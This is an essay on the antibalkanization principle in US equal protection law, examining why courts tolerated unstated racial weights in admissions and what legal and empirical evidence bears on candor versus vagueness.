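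### Why it matters what people can see

Paul Mishkin explained how the form of a preference could matter independently of its effects. He had helped defend the 16 reserved seats that Powell struck down, as one of the lawyers listed on the university's brief in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978). Mishkin (1983), in *Uses of Ambivalence*, nonetheless found real advantages in the kind of program that Powell had approved.

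His reasons were practical. Open numbers, whether an institution calls them quotas or set-asides, remind people of the *numerus clausus*, the ceiling that universities once placed on Jewish students. A program that runs on such numbers every year also keeps race in people's minds every year, and keeps hostility alive with it. A program on Powell's lines lacks "sharp edges," so people notice it less and accept it more readily. Mishkin conceded that the two kinds of program might produce the same results. He compared the vaguer one to a legal fiction, a statement that courts treat as true although everybody knows better, and thought that a euphemism could help people accept a measure that was needed. (Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the college's case, preferred honesty.)

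Michigan's published index had the features that worried him.

Neil Siegel and Post (2007), in *Theorizing the Law/Politics Distinction*, connect Mishkin's view of affirmative action to a tension that occupied him throughout his career. Lawyers expect a decision to follow from principle, while the public judges courts from outside, and the law needs the confidence of both. Under Powell's rule, for example, a school may not reserve 16 seats but may use a preference that fills about 16. A lawyer may find this odd, but the public may see a real difference. Siegel and Post think Mishkin exaggerated the conflict, because professional reasoning already absorbs popular values.

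Robert Post and Neil Siegel had already linked the Court's insistence on individualized consideration to fears of division. Post did so in his 2003 Foreword to the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of the Court's term, borrowing a phrase about the fear of "racial 'balkanization'" from the law professor Samuel Issacharoff. Neil Siegel made the link more exact in a 2006 *Duke Law Journal* article. In a sentence that Reva Siegel quotes, he concluded that the type of individualized consideration the Court requires in a given setting depends on how the Court expects racial criteria to affect balkanization over the long run.

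On the antibalkanization account, what individualized consideration requires depends on the context. A law school choosing one applicant in ten might have to read every file closely, while a school board assigning children to similar schools might not. The weakness of this approach is that judges have to predict race relations decades ahead, which their training doesn't equip them to do.

O'Connor had applied the same concern outside education in *Shaw v. Reno* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1993). North Carolina gained a twelfth seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and eventually drew a map with two mostly Black districts. One of them wound for about 160 miles and was no wider than a highway corridor for much of the way. The state attached no racial label to any voter. O'Connor, writing for five justices, nonetheless required strict scrutiny of districts drawn on racial lines,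 because racial gerrymandering "may balkanize us into competing racial factions." She also wrote that "appearances do matter" in drawing districts.

Justice O'Connor did not tell legislators to ignore race. The O'Connor Institute's *Shaw v. Reno* explains that they still had to be conscious of it to comply with the Voting Rights Act. But the districts they drew could not look as if they were based almost entirely on race. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Divided Rulings in the University of Michigan Affirmative Action Cases*, a commentary on the 2003 rulings, extended the point to admissions, arguing that a published number for race is a visible symbol, much as a grotesquely shaped district is.

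*Shaw* also weakens Eidelson's objection that a plaintiff who sues over division would only be standing in for the public. The Court let the North Carolina voters' case go ahead, although they did not claim that the map had weakened white votes, or even that they were white.

One objection to this concern with appearances is that equality should not depend on how things look. Stephen Stich, a law student, made this objection in *You can judge me based on race, but not if it hurts* (2014), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that campaigns for colorblind law. He argued that the Constitution promises equal protection and does not mention perceived equal protection. If the test is whether a policy divides people, they can suffer unequal treatment merely because they misunderstand the policy, and a government can cure a violation by persuading enough of them that the policy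 is fair. Stich added that such resentment presupposes some other idea of equality, since people who feel cheated must think they were owed something.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Neil Siegel's version of the argument, which concerns the long-run effects of a kind of policy, not how people feel in a poll this year. Appearances also matter elsewhere in the law. For example, an unbiased federal judge must step aside if people might reasonably question the judge's impartiality.

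However, the comparison depends on the word "reasonably." Without it, white parents who hated integration in 1954 would have had a constitutional argument. But judges need a view of fair treatment to decide which resentment is reasonable, and that view may settle the case without any mention of division. Stich and Simson both identify this gap, though they want opposite things from the Court.

### Labels and zones in Seattle

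Justice Anthony Kennedy gave the fullest judicial statement of the view in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007). Seattle let students choose among its public high schools. When a popular school had more applicants than places, the district applied a series of tiebreakers. One of them divided students into white and nonwhite and favored whichever group would move the school closer to the racial mix of the whole district, so it could count against a white student at one school and a nonwhite student at another. The next tiebreaker was distance from the school, where a hundredth of a mile could decide between two students.

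The Court held 5 to 4 that this plan and another in Jefferson County, Kentucky, were unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues would have forbidden nearly all use of race to integrate schools. Kennedy joined the four in voting against the plans but wrote separately that the four were too dismissive of government's interest in equal opportunity. In *Supreme Court Opinion Leaves Brown v. Board of Education 'Bent, Not Broken'*, published in Duke Today the day of the ruling, Neil Siegel called Kennedy's opinion both "a resounding endorsement of racial integration" and a restriction on classifying individual students.

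Kennedy objected to the labels. "Who exactly is white and who is nonwhite?" he asked. He thought that living under a label that the state assigns and a person cannot change was inconsistent with individual dignity. He also predicted that such labels would cause "a new divisiveness," with race becoming a bargaining chip in politics. But he said a district could act with race openly in mind when choosing sites for new schools, drawing attendance zones with neighborhood makeup in view, funding special programs, recruiting students and teachers in a targeted way, and keeping statistics by race. He doubted that any of these measures would need strict scrutiny. If they failed, a district could evaluate students individually, with race as one component, much as the law school had.

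Suppose a district wants more nonwhite students at a mostly white high school. It can turn away a white girl who chose the school because she is white, or it can redraw the school's zone to include a mostly nonwhite neighborhood and exclude her street. Either way, she ends up at a different school, and the district planned it for the same reason. As Reva Siegel points out, race can decide who gets what even when a district uses only zones. But under the new zone, the district tells the girl's parents that the reason is her address.

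Seattle first invited families to choose and then refused some of them their choice because of race. Those families had more to lose than families who are never offered a choice. Gudridge finds it hard to imagine that the refusals would not add to racial tension among the families.

Kennedy's reasoning is awkward support for holistic review, however. Law school officials who read an applicant's file also knew the applicant's racial label and could act on it, and Kennedy had dissented when the Court approved this. Holistic review hides how much the label counts but does not remove it. Someone who worries mainly about the indignity of being labeled will want zones, which label no one, or their equivalent in admissions, such as the Texas law that admits students by class rank. The case for holistic review has to rest more on Mishkin's point that people resent a preference less when they cannot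 see how far it extends.

### A promotion test in New Haven

Two years later Kennedy wrote for a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Many had studied for months, at considerable cost to themselves. White candidates did better than minority candidates, which led to a public argument that Kennedy called rancorous. The city faced threats of lawsuits whether or not it used the results, and it threw them out because of the racial gap. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued.

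The city was trying to obey Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, under which an employer may be liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one racial group without a business need for it. The same statute forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race. Kennedy held that New Haven had committed disparate treatment in trying to avoid disparate impact. According to the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR, Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the firefighters had no vested right to promotion and that nobody else had been promoted ahead of them.

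Some conservatives read the decision as a first step toward declaring disparate impact law unconstitutional. If it is wrong for a city to act on the racial results of a test, a statute that makes cities watch those results looks suspect too. Siegel reads the decision more narrowly. She thinks the city may have gone wrong by discarding a test after people had taken it, for publicly stated reasons about the race of those who passed. Kennedy wrote that an employer may still consider race beforehand, when designing a test to give everyone a fair chance.

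On her reading, the concern about division also gives the city a reason to look for a better test. New Haven had a mostly minority population and a fire department with a history of racial conflict. A test that kept almost every minority candidate out of the officer ranks, and did not clearly measure job skills, could estrange residents just as the cancellation estranged the firefighters.

This is a plausible reading, but *Ricci* is weaker evidence for antibalkanization than the Seattle case. Kennedy was interpreting a statute and avoided the constitutional question. The firefighters had also relied on the city's own rules, and one can think they deserved better without holding any theory of race relations. New Haven threw out every candidate's results, including those of Black candidates, so the case does add a second example, after *Shaw*, of a racial purpose causing trouble where government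 had assigned nobody a place by race.

It also shows how litigation can disturb the peace that the principle is meant to protect. Both sides in New Haven threatened to sue, and each had to describe its grievance in racial terms. Similarly, the law school in Michigan never said how much race counted, but the lawsuit led two experts to estimate it in court. If a rule tolerates a preference because few people can see it, the rule works badly when any rejected applicant can force the school to reveal that preference.

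The rule's vagueness makes such suits more likely. Anyone can tell whether a school has reserved seats, but lawyers argued for decades over whether a school's review was "truly individualized." The essay *SFFA* in the *California Law Review*, named for the group that sued Harvard, calls Powell's opinion a lifeline for affirmative action and contends that its terms almost guaranteed continuing dispute. Stich, writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, had a related worry that if courts replaced colorblindness with the antibalkanization principle, the losers would fight it bitterly, and the principle would then fail by its own standard.

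None of these writers measured how much resentment the lawsuits caused, and people can resent a preference without suing over it. Closing the courts to them might increase that resentment. Still, anyone who defends individualized consideration as a way to calm racial conflict has to count 45 years of lawsuits among its drawbacks.

### What the principle explains

Two puzzles for the argument from respect for individuals seem easier to solve if the concern is division between racial groups. New York's transit authority could refuse to employ methadone patients as a class because a careless rule about them does not set racial groups against one another. The University of Michigan's college could not use a shortage of staff to justify its published racial bonus, since the shortage did not lessen the resentment that such a bonus causes.

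Reva Siegel tests the rival principles against Kennedy's position on schools. She asks how concealing a racial purpose in a facially neutral policy makes it more legitimate if the purpose is itself unconstitutional, a question to which colorblindness offers no good answer. She also asks why the form of government's efforts should matter if it may break down racial hierarchy, which antisubordination does not explain well either. A judge who cares about social cohesion can answer both questions, because concealment and form affect how people react.

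Her case against anticlassification is a little hasty. Someone who objects only to classifying individuals can reply that an attendance zone classifies nobody. Kennedy's words about labels and dignity fit that reading as well as hers, so the Seattle case alone is not enough to decide between the two principles.

O'Connor's opinions are better evidence. She approved of Michigan's law school classifying applicants one by one, but objected to North Carolina's district even though the state attached no label to any voter. Her decisions are consistent if the wrong is making race too visible, but if it is classifying individuals, she should have decided each case the other way. An opponent could reply that she saw the district itself as a classification, because she thought lines so strange could only be an effort to separate voters by race. But the strangeness of the lines is what exposed the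 classification, so this reply also depends on visibility.

The principle also fits the part of narrow tailoring that requires government to consider alternatives that do not use race. Such an alternative may have the same racial aim as the preference it replaces, and colorblindness gives no obvious reason to encourage it. Yuvraj Joshi calls this kind of approach racial indirection, and finds in the Court's affirmative action cases a general rule that the less directly government relies on race to reach a permissible goal, the fewer constitutional problems it will have.

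### A kind of equality, or only a limit on it

Siegel leaves open whether antibalkanization only limits the pursuit of equality or also contains its own idea of equality. If it is only a limit, government may pursue equality, however defined, as long as this does not threaten social cohesion too much. If it contains its own idea of equality, no group should be so marginal that its members feel like outsiders, and government may act to prevent this by means that do not stir up too much resentment.

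If a state's only public law school has almost no Native American students, antibalkanization gives the state a reason to respond only if it is an account of equality. If it is just a limit, it matters only once the state decides to act for some other reason. The purpose of individualized consideration also depends on which reading is right. Under the limit, it is a concession to applicants who might resent a preference. Under the account of equality, it has to reassure everyone, and a school that read each file with great care but still admitted almost no Native Americans would fail to reassure them.

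O'Connor's remarks about confidence in the path to leadership support the fuller reading, but the results of the cases support the narrower one. The Court allowed universities to seek a diverse class but never required them to, and most of the decisions in which justices worried about balkanization began as challenges to programs meant to help minorities. In practice, the principle limits what government may do for excluded groups and never obliges it to help them.

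The Court has also been selective about whose resentment matters, which Simson lists among the best-known criticisms of the approach. Gudridge's example is Kennedy's 2000 opinion in *Rice v. Cayetano*. Kennedy warned against law that generates hostility toward people because of their ancestry, and he supported the warning by quoting *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the 1943 decision that upheld a wartime curfew on Americans of Japanese descent. The justices in *Hirabayashi* had reasoned that years of discrimination might have increased these citizens' attachment to Japan. As Gudridge summarizes the logic, the country had treated them badly, so it had reason to fear them and could treat them worse. The Court thus treated white applicants' resentment as a reason to protect them, although it had treated the resentment it suspected in Japanese Americans as a reason to restrict them.

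Siegel proposes to apply the antibalkanization principle to practices that burden racial minorities too, beginning with policing. Officers who use race in deciding whom to stop also visibly sort people, and the people they stop have at least as much cause for resentment as a rejected applicant. If a court would strike down the award of 20 points for race on an admissions index because it estranges white applicants, it would need a reason to ignore how those stops affect Black residents.

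## Why the weight given to race had to stay unstated

Before 2023, the Supreme Court allowed universities to say that they considered race. Michigan's law school said so in its written policy, and Justice Powell attached Harvard's account of the practice to his 1978 opinion. But *Gratz* ruled out giving applicants a fixed number of points for race, so colleges that complied had no fixed weight to publish.

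A university could follow the rule against assigning race a fixed number and still estimate each year how much race had raised minority applicants' chances, then publish the estimate. Neither Michigan ruling forbade this. But the estimate would have helped the next plaintiff, and universities became less open even about whether they considered race. *Racial Indirection* (Joshi 2019) cites a study of nearly 1,000 colleges in which the share publicly declaring that they considered race in undergraduate admissions fell from 60 percent in 1994 to 35 percent in 2014. Some of those colleges had presumably stopped considering race, so the decline does not measure concealment alone.

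Universities also learned to avoid numbers in describing their goals. An early draft of the law school's policy said that the benefits of a critical mass were likely when minority students made up 11 to 17 percent of the class. The final version referred only to "meaningful numbers." Even "critical mass" could sound too numerical. When the Texas case first reached the Court in 2012, Justice Scalia suggested from the bench that the university call it a cloud instead. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his 2016 dissent that Texas had kept its goal vague to escape judicial review. Kennedy answered for the majority that the law prohibited the university from seeking a particular number of minority students, so nobody could fault it for not naming one.

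Kennedy's answer treats vagueness as a consequence of banning quotas. Similarly, a milder anticlassification view holds that the Court banned fixed weights because they stop officials from treating applicants as individuals, and that the public's ignorance of how much race counts is a by-product. On the antibalkanization view, that ignorance is part of how the rule works, because people resent a preference less when they cannot see its size. The law professor Heather Gerken, whom Joshi quotes, summed up this approach as "use race, but don't be obvious about it."

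### Two programs that would separate the explanations

A college could read every file closely and give race no fixed weight, yet publish a yearly estimate of the effect of race on admissions and tell any rejected applicant who asks how race figured in the committee's discussion. These disclosures would give someone who holds the milder anticlassification view no new reason to object, since the college gave each applicant the attention they were owed. Someone worried about balkanization could object to the disclosures themselves, because they would remove much of the protection against resentment that the flexible method was supposed to provide.

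Another college might secretly add 20 points for race while telling the public that it reads each file as a whole. Under anticlassification, the bonus is as objectionable as Michigan's index, and the lie makes the college's conduct worse. The practice is harder to condemn under antibalkanization, because people don't resent a bonus they have never heard of. Defenders of antibalkanization can reply that secrets get out, and that people who discover a hidden preference will be angrier than people who knew about an open one. That is probably true, but it makes the wrongness of the practice depend on how likely the college is to be caught.

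The University of Michigan used a rough version of each program. The tables its undergraduate college used in 1995 and 1996 were rigid and unknown to the public until Carl Cohen, a philosophy professor at the university, obtained them under the state's freedom of information law. A federal trial judge ruled in 2000 that the college's practices of those years were unlawful but upheld its later point system. He objected that the older practices worked like a quota, and secrecy played no part in his reasoning. The ruling fits anticlassification better, but it is a weak test because the tables were no longer secret when he judged them, and a court cannot rule on a program that is still hidden.

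Grutter's lawsuit made the law school an example of a flexible program with substantial disclosure. O'Connor's opinion cites an estimate by the school's expert of how the class would have looked without any use of race. She probably would not have included it if she had thought that the public must not learn how much race mattered. Antibalkanization is consistent with this disclosure only if it distinguishes between knowing how large a preference is overall and knowing that it decided one's own case.

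### Who lost a place

Suppose 10,000 people apply for 1,000 places at a college, and 1,000 of the applicants belong to a group the college prefers. The preference raises the number of places the group receives from 80 to 200.

| | With the preference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred group (1,000 applicants) | 200 admitted (20%) | 80 admitted (8%) |
| Everyone else (9,000 applicants) | 800 admitted (8.9%) | 920 admitted (10.2%) |

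The preference multiplies the group's chances by two and a half but lowers everyone else's by only 1.3 percentage points. Of the 8,200 applicants from outside the group whom the college rejects, 120, or about 1 in 68, would have been admitted without the preference. The other 8,080 would have been rejected anyway.

Now suppose the college admits by points, with a cutoff of 100 and a 20-point bonus for the preferred group. A white applicant who scored between 81 and 99 can see that the bonus would have put her over the cutoff. If the 9,000 other applicants scored at least as high as the preferred group, the bonus would put at least a fifth of them, or 1,800 people, over the cutoff. Only 800 reached it without the bonus, so at least 1,000 rejected applicants can truthfully say that they would have got in with the points that others received for race.

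Most of the rejected applicants who did not receive the 20-point bonus would have been rejected even if no one had received it. Abolishing the bonus would free 120 places, and the cutoff would fall just far enough to fill them, perhaps to 98. The applicant with 99 would then get in, but the applicant with 81 would still be rejected, even though both can point to the same bonus.

Holistic review gives applicants no score to compare with a cutoff. The college still rejects 120 people it would have admitted if it had not considered race, but neither the dean nor the applicants can identify them. Any of the 8,200 may therefore suspect, but cannot show, that race decided their case.

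In *The Causation Fallacy*, Goodwin Liu (2002) describes a mistake that the applicant with 81 points is likely to make. The mistake is to believe that when a white applicant is rejected and minority applicants with equal or weaker records get in, affirmative action is the likely cause. People who make it see that affirmative action greatly raises each minority applicant's chances and assume that it lowers each white applicant's chances by as much. But where white applicants greatly outnumber minority applicants and the college rejects most people, each white applicant's chances fall only slightly.

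Liu's best example is Allan Bakke. In 1974, 3,109 people applied to the Davis medical school through its regular program, which filled 84 of the school's 100 seats. Their average chance of admission was 2.7 percent, and it would have been 3.2 percent if they had competed for all 100. Bakke was a much stronger candidate than most, but even among the roughly 520 applicants who got an interview, reserving 16 seats lowered the average chance only from 19.2 to 16.2 percent. The school had not put him on its waiting list, and 32 other applicants it had not admitted were ahead of him, twice the number of reserved seats. The trial court found that he would have been rejected even without the special program.

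Bakke's is the most famous claim of displacement in American law, but the university's program probably did not displace him. He was admitted because the university stopped contesting whether he would have gotten in without the program. It wanted the Supreme Court to rule on whether such programs were constitutional, and it feared that a further trial about his chances would delay or prevent that ruling.

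Jennifer Gratz's case looked stronger. Among applicants with grades and test scores like hers, Michigan had admitted all 46 from minority groups and 121 of the 378 who were white, or 32 percent. Liu calculates that if the college had admitted everyone in this group at the same rate, the white applicants' chance would have been 39 percent, which he regards as a modest difference. A skeptic could fairly answer that this would have improved their chances by more than a fifth, and that the harm falls on individuals, since 120 people in the example above each lose a place.

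Liu also accepts that an applicant can suffer a legal injury without losing a place. The Supreme Court has held that being unable to compete on an equal footing is enough to bring a case. This covers the applicant who scored 81, whom the college would have admitted with the same bonus, but not applicants too weak to get in even with it. Those weaker applicants made up close to half of the rejected white applicants in the data Liu used from five selective institutions. So the fallacy affects how large a grievance is and who has one, but exposing it does not show that nobody does.

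Liu's arithmetic also bears on the form of a preference. Powell thought that an applicant who lost to someone with a plus factor could infer only that his combined qualifications had not outweighed the other person's. Liu agrees, but points out that the same inference was the most reasonable one for Bakke, who faced a quota. Changing the form of a preference while keeping its size affects what displaced applicants can find out, but not how many are displaced.

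Defenders of vagueness are too confident that hiding the weight reduces the fallacy. A college that published only the 20 points would mislead the applicant with 81. If it also published how many applicants had each score, she could work out that the preference had not changed her result. Holistic review keeps her from seeing the 20 points, but it also leaves the college unable to correct her if she blames race anyway. *Gratz* prevented colleges from trying the fuller disclosure because it banned the points themselves.

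The fallacy has also been hard to correct. *Obscuring Asian Penalty with Illusions of Black Bonus*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses Liu's argument to dispute the claim that preferences for Black applicants explain why Asian Americans face lower odds of admission to selective colleges. A ceiling on Asian American admissions would be a separate wrong, and ending the preferences would not necessarily remove it. Yet Glater (2024) observes that the justices gave causation little attention in the 237 pages of opinions they issued in the 2023 Harvard decision.

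### The dispute over candor

The justices had argued about openness since *Bakke*. Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, noted that Davis had openly stated a number while Harvard did not disclose the size of its preference. He saw no basis for preferring a program merely because it "proceeds in a manner that is not immediately apparent to the public." Justice Harry Blackmun added that under a program like Harvard's a school might "accomplish covertly what Davis concedes it does openly." Neither considered an open number a constitutional defect, and both would have let Davis keep its 16 seats.

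In *Gratz*, Justice Souter wrote that he would give Michigan's college "an extra point of its own for its frankness." He warned against turning equal protection into an exercise in which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball." Justice Ginsburg preferred the college's disclosed program to getting similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises." Both voted the same day to uphold the law school's review, and Souter was directly criticizing percentage plans like the one in Texas, which the federal government had recommended as race-neutral. But their reasoning makes it hard to see why the law school's silence about the weight it gave race should count in its favor.

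Joshi answers that being vague differs from being duplicitous, which means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. This distinction defends the law school better than the college with the secret spreadsheet, because the law school truthfully said that it used race and gave it no fixed weight.

But true statements can still leave a false impression. Powell's opinion borrowed Harvard's description of race as something that might "tip the balance" between candidates. Liu, who supports affirmative action, thinks this greatly understates its role. An applicant who had heard only that phrase would not have guessed the size of the gap at the five institutions Liu examined. Applicants there with SAT scores from 1200 to 1249 had a 60 percent chance of admission if they were Black and a 19 percent chance if they were white.

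Philosophers have a general test for such cases, usually called the publicity condition. Immanuel Kant held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing its principle would defeat its purpose. John Rawls similarly wanted citizens to be able to examine, from a shared public viewpoint, whether their institutions are just. The test allows secrecy when the reason for it can be made public. Juries, for example, deliberate in private, but a judge can explain why to anyone, including the person they convict.

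The anticlassification reason for having no number easily meets the publicity condition, since an admissions dean can tell a rejected applicant that a fixed weight would have kept the staff from considering her file properly. It is more awkward to tell her the antibalkanization reason, which is that the school avoided a number because she would have resented it. Mishkin published a version of this reason in 1983, and universities relied on Powell's rule for another forty years, so announcing the reason did not defeat its purpose in practice. But this may be because few rejected applicants read law reviews, and a reason does not meet the publicity condition just because the people it concerns are unlikely to hear it.

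A better version of the antibalkanization reason concerns the message the government sends when it classifies people by race openly. In *Secret Admissions*, Harpalani attributes this concern to O'Connor, drawing on her earlier opinions about contracts, broadcasting and electoral districts. In his account, she believed that open racial classification stigmatizes people and encourages everyone to judge by race, so if government had to use race at all, it should do so inconspicuously. A dean could give that reason in public. By printing a table of racial bonuses, the state does tell every applicant, every year, that it assigns value to race, and one can object to that message without wanting anyone deceived. Harpalani's stronger claim, that O'Connor saw secrecy itself as a virtue, goes further than her opinion in the law school case, where she praises flexibility.

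Other defenders are more willing to argue for concealment. The political scientist Daniel Sabbagh, whom Harpalani discusses, reasons that affirmative action is meant to make race matter less in American life, and that fully disclosing how much a program relies on race would work against this aim. Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel argue that laws that redistribute opportunities to lower-status groups cannot do so too transparently, because those who lose their advantage will retaliate. Joshi thinks the most powerful reason for some supporters to accept indirection is that it may have helped affirmative action survive when an open version would not have, though he concedes that nobody can say how much it contributed.

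This argument defends vagueness as a way to help a just policy survive its opponents, so it would appeal more to someone who believes in antisubordination than to someone who wants social peace for its own sake. People who think the policy unjust will see the same vagueness as a way to stop them from objecting, and they are among the people antibalkanization is meant to reconcile.

### Who can check an unstated weight

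Candor also matters because strict scrutiny is supposed to limit how much a university uses race, and judges cannot enforce a limit on something that nobody measures. Richard Sander, whose regressions found the larger preference at Michigan's law school, made this case in a 2012 essay, *Why Strict Scrutiny Requires Transparency*. *Thinking Hard About 'Race-Neutral' Admissions* (Danielson and Sander, 2014) summarizes the finding behind it, which is that racial preferences, if anything, grew after *Bakke*, *Gratz* and *Grutter*. Those rulings were meant to restrain the use of race, but they may have changed little beyond how universities described it. The finding does not establish that vagueness caused the growth, because schools also became more selective over the period, and a more selective school may need a larger preference to enroll the same share of minority students.

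Students who receive a preference may also want to know its size. Sander is known for the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that students learn less when their academic preparation is far below their classmates'. Danielson and Sander note that most people who worry about mismatch think small preferences may do no harm. If they are right, an admitted student needs to know whether the preference was small. The hypothesis is disputed, and Liu cites evidence that minority students at highly selective colleges graduate at higher rates and earn more than similar students elsewhere. But students can't judge how either claim applies to them if the school has never calculated the size of their preference.

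Harpalani observes that if the Court had upheld the college's index, everyone would have known that 20 points out of 150 was acceptable. Instead, schools had to keep race from being "predominant" without knowing when it became so. In *The Goose and the Gander*, Salib and Krishnamurthi (2023) judge the schools more harshly, contending that most colleges' programs were "quasi-legal at best," that the colleges knew it, and that they deliberately obscured how the programs worked.

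An unstated weight can also hide a penalty. Harpalani traces holistic review to the 1920s, when Harvard, Yale and Princeton began to judge applicants on "character and fitness" and admitted fewer Jewish students as a result. Students for Fair Admissions, the group that sued Harvard, used this history to argue that the college was now limiting Asian Americans in the same way. A published index would have settled at least part of the question, because anyone could have checked whether it subtracted points from Asian Americans. Harpalani argues that the obscurity of holistic review helped the group take its case to the Supreme Court. This is a problem for antibalkanization, because a process meant to calm white applicants' resentment gave Asian American applicants grounds for suspicion.

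Cristina Rodríguez, another law professor whom Harpalani cites, raises an objection to defending individualized review as a form of respect. Under a point system, officials need to know only which group an applicant claims to belong to, but a reader who gives race a variable weight has to decide which members of the group have the more valuable racial experience. This gives officials the power to define what it means to be Black or Hispanic, and nobody can challenge their definition if they keep no record of how they reach it.

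Joshi warns supporters of affirmative action that openness about the weight given to race could be used against them. A hostile court could strike down vague programs because it cannot review them, and explicit programs because they rely too much on race. The conservative justices who demanded precision from Texas had no intention of upholding a precise program. Joshi is right about the danger, which gives universities a reason to fear disclosure but does not give the public a reason to do without it.

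### What experts could recover

Leaving the weight unstated did not keep it completely secret. In the 2018 Harvard trial, each side's economist used logistic regression on six years of applicant data to estimate the weight Harvard gave to race. Such an estimate can be used to remove the effect of race and refill the class. David Card, who testified for Harvard, calculated that the African American share of admitted students would then fall from 14 to 6 percent and the Hispanic share from 14 to 9 percent. The trial judge found that race was decisive for about 45 percent of admitted African American and Hispanic applicants.

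Card and his opponent, Peter Arcidiacono, agreed that Harvard gave these applicants a substantial preference. They disagreed about whether it penalized Asian Americans, and the answer depended largely on whether the model included Harvard's "personal rating," a score for qualities such as kindness and courage on which Asian American applicants did worse on average. Arcidiacono thought race had influenced the rating itself, so he left it out of his preferred model, and he found a penalty. Card included it and found no significant effect. Joshi reports that Harvard's lawyers told the court the other side's statistics rested on "a contrived model of the Harvard admissions process." With a point system, nobody would have needed to choose a model, since the weight was written into the college's own rule.

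Regression also gives results only for groups. For the college with 10,000 applicants, it could show that the preference displaced about 120 people and which kinds of applicant were most likely to be among them, but not who they were. It also requires data that universities released mainly when sued, at least until the government began ordering disclosure in 2025. The public therefore learned roughly how much race counted only after years of litigation. The delay may have made the disclosure more divisive, because the figures came out as evidence of something Harvard was accused of hiding.

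Pursuing a racial goal indirectly can also make a university worse at choosing students. In *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?* (2003), the economists Jimmy Chan and Erik Eyster modeled an admissions office that wants both able students and a diverse class but may not consider race. If minority applicants have lower scores on average, the office can still raise their share by giving less weight to scores. It then turns away some strong applicants of every race in favor of weaker ones.

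In a hypothetical case, a college has 100 places and wants 20 minority students. Its applicants are 90 white and 10 minority students with high scores, and 60 white and 40 minority students with middling scores. If the college may consider race, it can admit all 10 high-scoring minority students, 10 of the middling ones and 80 high-scoring white students, so 90 of the 100 have high scores. If it may not consider race, it has to treat everyone with the same score alike. The only way to fill the class and reach 20 is then to admit two-thirds of the high scorers and one-third of the middling ones. That class has about 67 high scorers, and the college has rejected a third of the high-scoring minority students.

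Individualized consideration avoided this problem because readers could see an applicant's race and had no need to blur the scores. The problem arises with facially neutral substitutes, which narrow tailoring required universities to consider and state bans forced some to adopt. Danielson and Sander similarly conclude that such substitutes must be larger and broader than a racial preference to produce the same racial mix. Harpalani foresees that schools that fear lawsuits may be tempted to record fewer test scores and staff ratings, because plaintiffs use them to show racial differences in admissions. That would make the schools' decisions harder to challenge, but their own staff would also know less about applicants.

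## Evidence on whether less visible preferences cause less resentment

The antibalkanization case for leaving the weight of race unstated depends on the prediction that a preference of a given size will cause less hostility if people cannot see how large it is. Judges have mostly trusted their own sense of how people react. Joshi cites law professor Jerry Kang's complaint that the Court built affirmative action law on common-sense assumptions about balkanization, although very little is known about its causes.

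Psychologists and survey researchers have studied reactions to affirmative action for decades. Their work bears on whether people accept some forms of preference more readily than others, whether hearing about a preference worsens their view of the group it helps, and whether they overestimate the size of a preference when they aren't told it.

### Stronger preferences and more visible ones

Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment*, pooled 35 years of research covering at least 126 samples and 29,000 people. They examined how attitudes varied with the features of a plan, the person judging it and the way the employer presented it. The results generally fitted three familiar explanations of opposition: self-interest, a sense that the procedure is unfair, and racism.

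Researchers often vary a plan's strength, meaning how far it lets race or sex affect the decision. The weakest plans only recruit more widely. Stronger ones use race to break ties, and the strongest can put a minority candidate ahead of a better-qualified white one. In two experiments, Kravitz, Bludau and Klineberg (2008, *The Impact of Anticipated Consequences, Respondent Group, and Strength of Affirmative Action*) found that attitudes grew steadily more negative as strength rose. Kravitz and Klineberg (2004, *Predicting Affirmative Action Attitudes*) analyzed two studies and found that opinion also divided more along racial lines as plans got stronger, which is close to what proponents of antibalkanization warn about.

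But this scale measures how strong a preference is, not how visible it is. Both Michigan programs belong in the strongest category, since each could admit a minority applicant ahead of a white applicant with better grades. The programs differed in whether anyone could look up the weight each gave to race.

| | Smaller preference | Larger preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight stated** | A quota in proportion to qualified applicants | Michigan's 20 points |
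| **Weight unstated** | A flexible review in which race rarely decides | Michigan's law school |

The quota in the table comes from *Affirmative Reaction* (Knight and Hebl, 2005). If a tenth of the qualified applicants are Black, a tenth of the places go to Black applicants. Everyone can see the number, but being Black does not improve a qualified applicant's chances on average. A tiebreak can favor minority applicants more than this quota does, without any published number.

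In experiments on the strength of affirmative action plans, researchers usually tell participants what each plan does and compare reactions to milder and stronger plans. The antibalkanization claim instead concerns how resentment changes when a preference stays the same size but the weight given to race is no longer stated. Descriptions of stronger plans also tend to make race more prominent, so a hostile reaction could be due to the plan's strength or to the prominence of race.

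Another confound is that plans that give less weight to merit also tend to raise the target group's numbers more aggressively, as *Meritocracy and Opposition to Affirmative Action* points out. People who dislike such plans may be objecting to the method or to the result. The antibalkanization argument depends on their objecting to the method. If white applicants mainly mind losing places, a flexible review in which they lose the same number of places should anger them about as much once they notice.

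### Explaining a preference instead of hiding it

Knight and Hebl tested whether a university could increase support for a preference by explaining it. They gave 216 white undergraduates at a small private university in the South a memo announcing a new affirmative action plan there. The memo's 12 versions combined three kinds of plan with four approaches to justification: giving no reason, stressing past barriers to minority students, stressing the benefits of diversity for all students, or stressing both. The students then rated the plan's fairness and benefits, and said how likely they were to resist it or complain about it to others.

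The justification that stressed benefits to both minority and majority students raised support the most, so a university may be able to reduce opposition while telling people exactly what it is doing. The evidence is thin, though, because only about 18 people read each version and all of them were from one university. They also reported what they would do about an imaginary plan, and none had just been rejected by a school.

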